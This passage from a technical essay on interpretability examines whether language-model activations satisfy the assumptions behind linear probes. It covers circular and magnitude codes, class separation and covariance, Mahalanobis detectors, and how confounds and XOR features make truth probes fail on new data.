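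As with weekdays, the constant shift fails. Adding 1 always moves the straight part by the same amount, but it also moves the number 36 degrees around the period-10 circle, in a direction that depends on the last digit. Adding 10 leaves the number's position on the three smaller circles unchanged but moves it 36 degrees around the period-100 circle.

Circles with shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers more widely. Neighbours are 0.06 radii apart on the period-100 circle and 0.62 radii apart on the period-10 circle, and even and odd numbers lie at opposite ends of the period-2 line. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track whether a sum is even, Llama's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring answers.

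A strong periodic signal doesn't guarantee an accurate linear probe. *Convergent Evolution* compares a transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer's. But a linear probe for the last digit performed at chance on the LSTM and got 85 per cent of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on the transformer. The probe failed on the LSTM because its vectors varied too much among numbers with the same last digit.

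### One direction at several lengths

A network can also use the same direction for several concepts and distinguish them by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. Giving every token its own direction at every position would take 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions. These networks instead used one vector per token and scaled it by the token's position.

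Suppose a single number h = x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 encodes three tokens, where each token xⱼ is 1 or −1. The eight possible sequences give eight evenly spaced values from −1.75 to 1.75. The sign of h gives the first token. The second token is 1 at the two highest values, −1 at the next two, 1 at the next two and −1 at the lowest two, so the best linear probe for it is only 75 per cent accurate. The best linear probe for the third token is 62.5 per cent accurate. The separation ratio κ falls from 1.79 for the first token to 0.49 for the second and 0.22 for the third, because variation from the larger terms counts as spread.

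Changing x₂ from −1 to 1 always adds 1 to h, whatever the other tokens are, so the shift is constant even though linear readout fails. The circle of days is the opposite case, because a probe can read each day from it but "one day later" has no constant shift.

In the networks with 48 and 64 dimensions, Csordás and colleagues looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, but swapping the contents of these subspaces almost never changed the output as intended. They then added the difference between learned vectors for the new and old tokens, scaled by position, and this worked 83 and 87 per cent of the time. The added vector did not depend on the rest of the sequence. Neither linear probes nor probes with a hidden layer could decode the final state. The network decodes it by producing the token with the largest magnitude, removing that token's contribution and repeating.

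Networks with 512 or more dimensions did have separate subspaces, so this code may result from having too few dimensions. *Order by Scale* reports a code based on relative magnitudes in an attention-only transformer, so such codes aren't unique to recurrent networks.

### When redefining the concept makes it linear

A concept can also look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong one. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that nonlinear probes could read the board from OthelloGPT, the Othello network mentioned earlier, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the stones by owner instead of colour:

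| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a stone is black if it belongs to the current player on an odd turn or to the opponent on an even one. This makes colour an XOR of ownership and turn. If ownership shifts the activation by the same vector on every turn, and the four combinations of ownership and turn are equally common, then black and white stones have the same mean activation. A linear probe trained on log loss therefore learns nothing about colour.

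The 75 per cent accuracy is consistent with this. If the test positions are spread evenly over the game, about 46 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that classifies all the empty squares correctly would reach 75 per cent overall with only about 54 per cent accuracy on the occupied squares.

Redefining the concept can make almost any claim of linearity true, though. The weekday circle is linear if the concepts are the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which is how Engels and colleagues trained their probe. A new definition therefore needs evidence beyond the probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues added the ownership vectors to the activations to flip a stone, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's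 moves or only to the opponent's.

### Linear in a wider sense

Lee and colleagues' survey lists circles, helices and magnitude codes as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Olah argues that circular features can still be linear, because his definition requires only that features combine by addition and scale with intensity. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin (which a constant bias may move), and moving outwards along that ray represents the same thing more strongly. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say that by "not linear" they meant only "not one-dimensional".

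Gupta and colleagues' measurements at least roughly support both properties for weekdays. They took excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and substituted the other six days. The preceding text moved all seven activations by nearly the same vector, and subtracting that vector reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii. The shift from Monday to Tuesday is therefore nearly constant across contexts, even though the shift for "one day later" depends on the starting day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards along one day's ray as the odds became more even, ending 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre.

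The wider definition keeps much of what makes linearity useful. An activation is still a sum, so a researcher can trace how much each earlier component contributed to it. A probe for one fixed property, such as "Tuesday", still corresponds to a direction.

But the concept as a whole no longer has a direction, a mean difference or a single value of κ. Linear readout isn't guaranteed either, because the vectors to neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel and therefore hard to tell apart. Olah considered adding linear readout as a third requirement for this reason. Lying in a subspace is weak evidence of structure for a concept with few values, since seven points, one for each day of the week, always fit in six dimensions. A plane that contains the days also contains points that no day produces. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts with many values, accordingly treats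 flat subspaces and curved manifolds as different kinds of representation.

Magnitude codes do not meet even the wider definition. The vector for a token in the second position has the same direction as the vector for that token in the first position but is shorter, so its length encodes position, not intensity. Addition can also fail. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines activations that vary with the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. Combining the curves for the two parameters did not predict the activations when both changed.

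### Polynomial probes and local regions

If linear probes are too limited, a researcher has to decide which nonlinear ones to allow. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild conditions, two models with the same output scores have final activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Because a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary in this way, a family of probes should contain the same scores after any such change. If those scores also depend linearly on a finite number of adjustable coefficients, the family must consist of all polynomials up to some degree (or contain only zero).

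The sine function shows why other families fail. Rescaling the coordinates turns sin(h₁) into sin(2h₁), sin(3h₁) and so on, and no finite set of functions can produce all of these as linear combinations. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree 1.

The degree roughly measures how far a code is from linear. XOR needs degree 2, because the product of two linear scores can separate it. Classes with equal means but different variances also need degree 2. In the magnitude example, the sign of h(h² − 1) gives the second token, so that token needs degree 3, and the third token needs degree 7.

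In 4,096 dimensions, a full polynomial of degree 2 has about 8.4 million coefficients, and one of degree 3 has 11.5 billion. Lee and Kondor therefore restrict the quadratic part to a few products of linear scores, a form that is also preserved under changes of coordinates. On a task that required comparing two words for grammatical agreement, a single product raised AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points over linear probes in Pythia models of several sizes.

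*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into many Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and covariance. This method doesn't assume a single peak or a shared covariance. It describes an activation by its region and its displacement from that region's centre, so a direction needs a consistent meaning only within one region. On steering benchmarks, the method often did better than sparse autoencoders, which use the same directions everywhere.

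## Which conditions measured activations satisfy

Dividing activations into regions is useful if real classes have several peaks or different covariances. Researchers have rarely measured this directly, and many published figures describe a layer's activations as a whole rather than the two classes of a single concept. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured separation, shape and covariance on the same classes. They recorded last-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for factual and hallucinated (false or unsupported) answers, which came from three existing datasets rather than from the models.

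### How far apart the classes are

If both classes have Gaussian scores with the same spread, AUROC equals Φ(√2·κ), so we can convert the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset into separation ratios.

| Score | AUROC | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 | 0.69 |
| LDA with a regularized covariance | 0.920 | 0.99 |
| Regularized logistic regression | 0.952 | 1.18 |

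The direct measurements roughly agree. Cohen's d, which equals d′ when the classes are the same size, was between 1.16 and 1.69 along the mean difference, so κ was between about 0.58 and 0.85. Sorscher and colleagues' results imply a much higher κ, of 2 or more, for object categories in ResNet50. With κ = 1.18, Gaussian classes would have an error rate of 12 per cent, but the upper bound for classes of any shape is 42 per cent.

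The difference between the means accounted for less than 3 per cent of the activations' total variance. Marks's strong condition requires the variance in every direction to be small relative to the distance between the means, so it probably fails here, even though a probe works fairly well.

These figures come from favourable layers, because Lee, Seo and Lim used the layer where a probe did best. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also selects a favourable layer, the one with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. The labels may also track something other than truth. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that the truthful answers in TruthfulQA, one of the three datasets, are longer and more hedged than the false ones. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.546 in Lee, Seo and Lim's data, but a probe could still have used the hedging.

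### Very large coordinates and narrow cones

A few coordinates of a language model's activations can be 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds them in coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of GPT-2 and 788, 1384 and 4062 of a Llama model. These "massive activations" occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), and they stay nearly constant from one input to another.

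A constant coordinate can dominate the cosine between two activations even though it contains no information about the input. Suppose 4,095 coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the remaining one is always 100. The cosine between two activations is then about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, although they are unrelated in every coordinate that varies. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) points out more generally that the cosine treats all dimensions equally, while only the dimensions along which the data vary are important.

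The same coordinate does not affect the mean difference or the covariance, because subtracting one activation from another cancels it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that massive activations can dominate an activation's length while adding little variance.

Very large activations at a few tokens cause trouble when a researcher averages over all the tokens in a text. If a coordinate is 3,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is 60 in a text of 50 tokens and 30 in a text of 100. If one class has longer texts, this coordinate could make up most of the difference between the class means. The researcher can fix this by leaving out the first token and any delimiters with the same problem.

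Activations can also crowd into a narrow cone, a pattern called anisotropy. If every activation is a common vector m plus variation with mean zero and covariance Σ, the typical cosine between two activations is about

‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + tr Σ)

When ‖m‖² is nine times the total variance, this is 0.9. Two class means can therefore point in almost the same direction even if the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Subtracting the overall mean removes the cone and leaves Δμ, Σ and κ unchanged.

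Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is an invertible change of coordinates, so it leaves κ unchanged too. Its main benefit is to stop coordinates with large variance from dominating a regularized probe.

Dividing each activation by its length is different, because the divisor varies between inputs. This helps when some activations are longer than others in all coordinates, but does harm when one coordinate accounts for most of the length. If most coordinates are about 1 but one is 3,000, dividing by length makes the others about 47 times smaller than at an ordinary token.

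### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, which is 3 less than the average fourth power of the standardized values and is zero for a Gaussian. If a distribution has excess kurtosis γ, a variance estimated from n examples has a relative standard error of about √((γ + 2)/n). With 1,000 examples, this is 4.5 per cent for a Gaussian and 24 per cent for γ = 55.

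A single extreme input can distort both the mean and the variance. Among 1,000 examples with variance 1, one that lies 100 standard deviations from the mean moves the mean by only 0.1 but raises the estimated variance to about 11. The estimated standard deviation more than triples, and κ falls accordingly.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) explains why transformer activations can have heavy tails. Mixing d independent coordinates that contribute equally makes values more Gaussian, dividing their excess kurtosis by d. But most transformer layers add an update to the existing activation instead of replacing it. If the activation supplies a share ρ of the sum's variance and is independent of the update, the sum keeps a fraction ρ² of the activation's excess kurtosis. For example, adding an update with a tenth of the activation's variance preserves 83 per cent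 of the activation's excess kurtosis.

Measurements vary widely even within one network. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports that in a small transformer, the inputs to the first block's neurons had excess kurtosis between 29 and 79 after training, while the typical value for the activations leaving that block was −0.12. These figures describe how the coordinates of a single activation are distributed, whereas a class-conditional distribution describes how activations vary between inputs. The two need not be similar. For example, an activation with one huge coordinate that is the same for every input has very high kurtosis across its coordinates but may be Gaussian across inputs.

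Other measurements also don't separate the inputs by concept. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that activations entering the feedforward layers of several language models mostly have one peak and are roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a normality test (although it lists six that pass, not five) and that the values in layer 23 have two peaks.

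Lee, Seo and Lim tested each class separately and rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations. However, skewness was at most 0.55 in absolute value and excess kurtosis was between −1.1 and 0.2, so the tails were about as heavy as a Gaussian's, or lighter. With thousands of examples, a normality test also detects harmless deviations. For 10,000 examples, a skewness of 0.1 is four standard errors from zero.

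### One peak or several

*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026), which presents a detector for machine-written text, gives the clearest report of classes with a single peak. Liang and Li averaged activations over the last eight layers and the final 20 per cent of each text's tokens in GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The averaged vectors had similar lengths, about 18.8 in the Llama model for all four kinds of text they examined. After dividing each vector by its length, they projected each class onto the direction of its own mean and found one peak for both human-written and machine-written text.

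Neither result shows that a class forms a single cluster. Lengths can be similar because the network normalizes its activations or because one large constant coordinate dominates them. The class mean is also a poor direction for finding clusters. If a class consists of two equally common, equally tight clusters of unit vectors, 60 degrees apart, the class mean points halfway between them. Both clusters then have an average score of cos 30°, or 0.87, so the histogram has one peak.

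Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that classes often contain several clusters. They grouped last-token activations from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of groups around their averages. The groups corresponded to different kinds of request.

However, k-means finds groups whether or not the data have separate peaks. It splits a single Gaussian at its mean into two groups whose centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and this split accounts for 64 per cent of the variance along the line between them. The groups can also differ in meaning without being separate peaks, because a concept such as formality can vary smoothly across one broad cluster. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore show that classes vary in interpretable ways, but not that they have several peaks.

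Pooling could explain part of the disagreement. If tokens in the same text fall into different clusters, averaging their activations tends to leave one peak in the middle. But averaging preserves a property that stays the same throughout a text, such as its topic. Liang and Li plotted scientific abstracts, news, reviews and stories separately, which removed much of the variation in topic before they looked for peaks.

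The choice of inputs probably matters more. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) studied activations in the image generator Stable Diffusion for ten concepts, such as "horse" and "castle". All the concepts shared a set of prompt templates, with only the concept word changed, and the activations from each concept's 50 prompts formed a compact group. A broader class can split into two groups. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that images and texts occupy separate cones in models such as CLIP, so the distribution for a class containing both pictures and captions of dogs would probably have two peaks.

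To settle the question, someone would have to vary the pooling and the range of inputs separately in the same model. Neither Liang and Li nor Abdullaev and colleagues did this.

The most negative excess kurtosis that Lee, Seo and Lim found for hallucinations could come from a class with two peaks or from one with a single flat peak. Two equal Gaussian clusters centred on −m and m, with m in units of each cluster's standard deviation, have an excess kurtosis of −2m⁴/(1 + m²)². This is −0.5 when the second peak first appears, and reaches −1.1 when the centres are about 3.4 standard deviations apart. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. A dip test would help to distinguish these cases.

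### Whether the covariances match

Lee, Seo and Lim compared the activation covariances of factual and hallucinated answers in TruthfulQA. For each class, they calculated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the top 20 principal components. The correlation between the two classes' eigenvalues was 0.964 for Qwen, 0.980 for Llama and 0.982 for Mistral. They conclude that the classes differ in their means, not their covariances.

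This is weak evidence, because two lists of rapidly falling numbers tend to be highly correlated. If one class had eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the other had 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first 20 would have a correlation of 0.96, although the twentieth eigenvalues would differ by a factor of 20. Doubling all of one class's variances doesn't change the correlation. The comparison also ignores the directions of the principal components. The covariances diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1) have identical eigenvalues, but their directions of greatest variance are perpendicular.

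In another experiment, they removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, and the AUROC of a linear probe fell to 0.499. But the LEACE theorem implies that a probe trained on log loss fails this way whenever the class means are equal, so the result provides no evidence about the covariances. Testing a nonlinear classifier on the altered activations would have been more informative.

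Their better evidence is that, on the unaltered activations, a neural network with 256 hidden units always had an AUROC within 0.002 of logistic regression's. A large difference in covariance would often help a nonlinear classifier, so this result suggests that the differences were small or too complicated to learn from the available data.

Liang and Li found a similar amount of spread in the activations for human and machine text. They modelled each class on the unit sphere with a density proportional to exp(c·mᵀf), where f is the activation divided by its length, m is the direction of the class mean and c measures how concentrated the class is. The two estimates of c were similar. If c is equal and the model is right, the log-odds are linear in f. But the model assumes that each class spreads equally in all directions around its mean, so similar values of c don't show that the covariances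 match in every direction.

There is also indirect evidence that covariances differ between classes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) constructs steering vectors from directions in which the target class varies a lot and other classes vary little. If the covariances were equal, the ratio of target-class variance to other-class variance would be the same in every direction, and the method would only be selecting sampling noise. Good results from such a method suggest that covariances differ for some concepts, but they don't show by how much.

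### What Mahalanobis detectors reveal

Researchers have examined the shared-covariance assumption more carefully in out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike those a classifier learned from. A common method calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from an activation h to each class mean,

(h − μc)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μc)

and flags the input if even the smallest distance is large. Here Σ is one covariance matrix for all classes, as in LDA.

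Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested this method on 44 image classifiers and checked its assumptions in some of them. For SwinV2-B, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, they compared the lengths of real activations with those of samples simulated from Gaussian classes with the fitted means and covariance. The simulated lengths hardly varied within a class, while the real ones varied widely and had heavy tails.

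To compare covariances, they rescaled the activations so that the shared covariance became the identity. They then averaged the squared difference between each class's variance along a random direction and 1, over directions and classes, to get a score. The square root of this score gives the typical relative difference in variance. Each table cell gives the figure before and then after dividing activations by their length. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

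| Model | Typical difference in variance | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 51% / 35% | 41.6% / 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 49% / 39% | 39.8% / 32.5% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 22% / 22% | 25.7% / 28.3% |

Sampling error cannot explain differences this large. If the classes were Gaussian with the same covariance and had n examples each, the expected score would be about 2/n. The classifiers had more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, so sampling alone would produce a typical difference of only about 4 or 5 per cent.

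Normalization reduced the mismatch where lengths varied a lot and brought the distributions closer to Gaussian, but it didn't make the covariances equal. Detection got slightly worse in the ViT model, whose lengths already roughly fit a Gaussian model, but across all 44 models the average share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent.

Good detection doesn't show that the assumptions hold. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that performance varied with two other properties: how quickly the within-class variance fell from the widest directions to the narrowest, and the number of directions in which neighbouring activations varied. They also divided activations by ‖h‖^β instead of ‖h‖ and found that the best β depended on the model and data, so dividing by ‖h‖, which projects activations onto a sphere,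 isn't always the best repair.

A score like Müller and Hein's would be easy to calculate for a concept in a language model, but no one seems to have published one. In the vision results, networks with similar classification accuracy can differ greatly in how closely their classes share a covariance, so a score for one language model may not apply to another.

### Neural collapse

Some classifiers nearly meet all the conditions at the end of training. Neural collapse occurs when training continues after a classifier already fits its training examples. The last-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means move towards even spacing. *MahaVar* (2026) uses this structure to design a Mahalanobis detector.

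If the collapse were complete, every class would be a single point and κ would be infinite. Before that, the classes can have different covariances even as their variances shrink. For example, variances of 0.01 and 0.0001 are both small, but the first is 100 times the second.

There are two reasons to expect less collapse in language models. Their classes are next words, and many different words can follow the same context, so the model usually cannot fit its training data perfectly. Vocabularies also tend to be much larger than d, so the class means cannot all be equally far apart, as they can be in a classifier with few classes.

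A concept such as truth is not one of these training classes. Two true statements can require different next words, so training has to preserve differences between them. As expected, factual and hallucinated answers are far from collapsed, with κ around 1.2 and less than 3 per cent of the variance along the mean difference. These results don't show whether contexts with the same next word collapse in the last layer.

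Even for one concept, separation can be temporary. In the Boolean task that Chun and colleagues studied, separability rose briefly before the model wrote an intermediate answer, then rose again by a smaller amount when a later step required that answer. The result of any check therefore applies to a particular token position as well as a particular layer.

### Why tests in all dimensions fail

Testing whether each class is Gaussian in all d dimensions and whether the two covariance matrices are equal provides almost no information when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

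If a class has n ≤ d + 1 examples in general position in d dimensions, an invertible linear map followed by a shift can turn them into any other n points in general position. These maps keep Gaussian data Gaussian, so a normality test should give the same result before and after one is applied. Such a test must therefore give the same result for every set of n points in general position. For example, every point's squared Mahalanobis distance from the sample mean, calculated with the inverse of the sample covariance within the space that the points span, is (n − 1)²/n. A test based on these distances therefore cannot distinguish Gaussian data from other data in general position.

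Tests of equal covariance have a similar problem. A thousand examples vary in only 999 independent directions, so in 4,096 dimensions two such samples from the same continuous distribution vary within spaces that have no direction in common. The first sample therefore always varies along some direction in which the second doesn't, even though the true covariances are identical.

Estimating covariance reliably takes many more examples than dimensions. If the true covariance is the identity and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the largest appears to be 34 times the smallest. With far more data, tests of equal covariance become reliable, but then they reject equality because of differences too small to affect a probe. Lee, Seo and Lim had 4,135 TruthfulQA examples in total, so at least one of the two classes had fewer examples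 than the models had dimensions.

### Checking the conditions with few examples

A researcher can still estimate how far each condition fails along the directions that matter. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Split the inputs into a training set and a test set. Keep related inputs, such as a statement and its negation, in the same set. Before fitting anything, look for coordinates with very large means or variances, and check whether a few tokens or inputs cause them.

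2. Use the training set to choose the directions to examine. These should include the mean difference, a regularized probe and the leading principal components within each class. For the discriminant direction, replace the covariance estimate S with (1 − λ)S + λ(tr S/d)I, which moves its eigenvalues towards their average, and choose λ using the training set alone.

3. Project the test activations onto these directions and calculate each class's variance separately. Use them to calculate κ and the ratio of the two variances. With 300 Gaussian test examples in each class, sampling error can easily change this ratio by a factor of 1.25. Heavy tails make it less certain, so it is safer to estimate the error by resampling the inputs.

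4. Run a dip test on each class's projections, correcting for the number of directions tested. Include directions other than the probe, which tends to hide a class's clusters.

5. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of directions and λ.

Regularization matters in the second step because the directions with the least variance in an estimated covariance are mostly noise. When Lee, Seo and Lim rescaled the activations to make the covariance the identity before training a logistic probe, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 because the rescaling amplified those directions. A probe restricted to three directions did better than one that used every dimension when there were 200 or fewer examples, but the full probe did better with 500 or more.

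Reducing the activations to their leading principal components makes covariances easier to compare. In Chun and colleagues' data, the activations occupied about 10 dimensions by two estimates, one of which was the participation ratio. But all 256 inputs had the same format, and activations from more varied text would probably occupy more dimensions. The reduction also discards low-variance directions, which can matter. In one of the image models that Janiak and colleagues studied, detection worked best using mostly the directions with the least variance.

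Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels measures how well it does when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Lee, Seo and Lim obtained an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003 with shuffled labels, so their probes' scores didn't come from fitting noise. To test for equal variances, the researcher should subtract each class's mean before shuffling. Otherwise the shuffled groups mix both classes, and the distance between the means inflates their variance.

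Shuffling the class labels does not help test whether each class has a single peak, because mixing two well-separated, single-peaked classes gives each shuffled group two peaks. The dip test instead compares the data with samples from a uniform distribution, the usual reference for a single peak.

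## How violations affect probes on new data

Measurements of separation, shape and covariance describe only the dataset they were made on. When a researcher applies a probe to new data, its weights w and threshold stay the same, but the class means and covariances may change. If the new class means differ by Δμ′, the average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔμ′. The probe can fail if this difference shrinks or changes sign, if scores vary more within each class, or if both classes' scores shift relative to the threshold. Shifting all scores by the same amount can lower accuracy but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the inputs keep the same ranking.

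### A feature that is correlated with the concept

The mean difference can change even if the network represents the concept in exactly the same way, because other features contribute to it. Take Marks's four-cluster model, with μa and μb perpendicular and of length δ = 4, noise of standard deviation σ = 1 in every direction, and a true for half the inputs. In the training data, b is true for 80 per cent of the inputs with a and 20 per cent of those without it. The mean difference is then

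Δμ = μa + (0.8 − 0.2)·μb = μa + 0.6μb

so a probe along it gives b 60 per cent as much weight as a. The discriminant direction Σ⁻¹Δμ divides each component by the within-class variance along it. That variance is 1 along μa, but 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 4² = 3.56 along μb, because b also varies within each class. The weight on b therefore falls to 0.6/3.56, or about 0.17 of the weight on a.

The table gives each probe's accuracy for three mixes of b, and on the inputs where a and b disagree.

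| Probe | Training mix (80/20) | b unrelated to a (50/50) | Correlation reversed (20/80) | a and b disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 94.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| Discriminant | 98.1% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| a only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Adjusting for covariance removes most of the damage but not the confound. On the training mix, the discriminant beats the probe that uses only a, because b helps predict a there. A researcher who compared the two by accuracy on held-out data from that mix would therefore choose the confounded discriminant.

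The adjustment works only because b sometimes differs from a in the training data. If b matched a for 99 per cent of the training inputs, b would hardly vary within each class, and its weight would rise to 85 per cent of a's weight. The discriminant would then misclassify 41 per cent of the inputs where a and b differ.

Adjusting for covariance can also increase a probe's error rate on new data. In the earlier example of two coordinates with correlation 0.9, the discriminant used the second coordinate to subtract noise from the first, which cut the error rate from 30.9 to 12.6 per cent. If the coordinates are uncorrelated in the new data, the same probe adds noise instead, and its error rate is 35.5 per cent. If the correlation is −0.9, the error rate is 39.4 per cent. The mean-difference probe has an error rate of 30.9 per cent in all three cases. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark,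 2023) applies the covariance correction only when the test inputs come from the training dataset.

*The Geometry of Truth* also reports that text probability is a confound whose correlation with truth changes sign between datasets. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for statements about cities. It was −0.63 for the negated statements, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained to tell probable from improbable text accurately classified the truth of statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the correlation was 0.95, but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those with a negative correlation.

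### A feature that never varies

Marks described a failure that can occur even when a and b are uncorrelated. If b is false for every training input, a and a XOR b have the same value on all of them, so no training method can distinguish the two.

Let the activation contain u when a is true and −u when it is false, and likewise x or −x for a XOR b. Let b have its own vector too, with all three perpendicular. While b is false, turning a on also turns the XOR on, so the activation moves by 2(u + x), and the probe learns the direction u + x. Once b is true, turning a on turns the XOR off, and the activation moves by 2(u − x). Along the probe, the distance between the classes changes from 2(‖u‖² + ‖x‖²) to 2(‖u‖² − ‖x‖²). If the XOR vector is r times as long as the vector for a, the fraction that remains is

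(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

This is also the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. In the next table, noise is equal in every direction and the classes are 4σ apart along u.

| r | Separation left when b is true | Accuracy, b false | Accuracy, b true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | −60% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

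A stronger XOR improves the score on the original dataset but makes the failure on new data worse. Covariance adjustment cannot help, because within each training class the activations vary along u + x only through noise. More training data of the same kind doesn't help either. The constant-shift condition fails here, since turning a on has a different effect when b is true.

Marks called a direction more salient if activations vary more along it. He argued that if models represented every XOR as saliently as the features, probes should fail on almost any new dataset. In practice, they usually get worse gradually as the data become less similar. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whose remark about XORs had prompted the experiment, replied that derived features should be less salient by default. He reasoned that a model devotes more of its weights to features it uses to lower its loss, and that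 XORs that arise as by-products should fade as more features enter the combination. He added that a probe along u + x can still classify everything correctly if a's part is large enough, as the rows for small r show. Marks's activations gave some support to Shah's view that XORs are less salient, since the XOR appeared only in the lower-variance principal components.

Low salience protects a probe less well when many features change at once. Suppose that m features are constant in training, that each has an XOR with a of relative length r, and that k of them change in the new data. The remaining separation is

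(1 + (m − 2k)r²)/(1 + mr²)

With 100 such features and r = 0.1, changing one leaves 99 per cent of the separation, changing half leaves 50 per cent, and changing all of them leaves none. This fits the gradual decline Marks described, although the calculation leaves out XORs of three or more features.

Shah also thought the problem was an ordinary spurious correlation between a and a XOR b. He compared it with agents trained in a game where monsters are almost always present and tested where there are none. Marks accepted that one could describe it this way, but doubted that researchers could control for arbitrary Boolean functions of features they don't care about. XORs are a little easier to control for. If the other features vary independently of a and of one another, and each is true half the time, then every XOR of a with them is uncorrelated with a. But the researcher still has to know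 which features to vary.

### Truth and negation

Marks trained a probe for truth on statements that began with "Alice:", and it worked well on statements that began with "Bob:". A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones. Each test changed a feature that was constant in training. By the formula above, the shift from false to true must depend little on the name and a lot on negation.

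*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports the same dependence in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. True and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G, separates them whether or not they are negated. The other, t_P, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements, so it represents the XOR of truth and negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes both directions from mean differences. If t_A is the average true affirmative activation minus the average false one, and t_N is the same for negated statements, then t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N and t_P to t_A − t_N. t_G and t_P are u and x from the constant-feature case, so anyone with labelled negations can measure r.

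Measured this way, r can depend on the layer. Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements and their negations in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets, so the XOR dominated. The directions were roughly perpendicular at layer 12, which corresponds to r = 1, and aligned in later layers. Model size also mattered, since true and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model.

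Shah's argument about salience is little reassurance here, because this XOR also has an ordinary meaning. True affirmative statements and false negated ones both name a city and the country it is in. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent such close associations, which are probably useful to a model. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 for these statements. One separated true from false statements, another separated statements by whether they would be true without any "not", and the third separated negated from affirmative statements.

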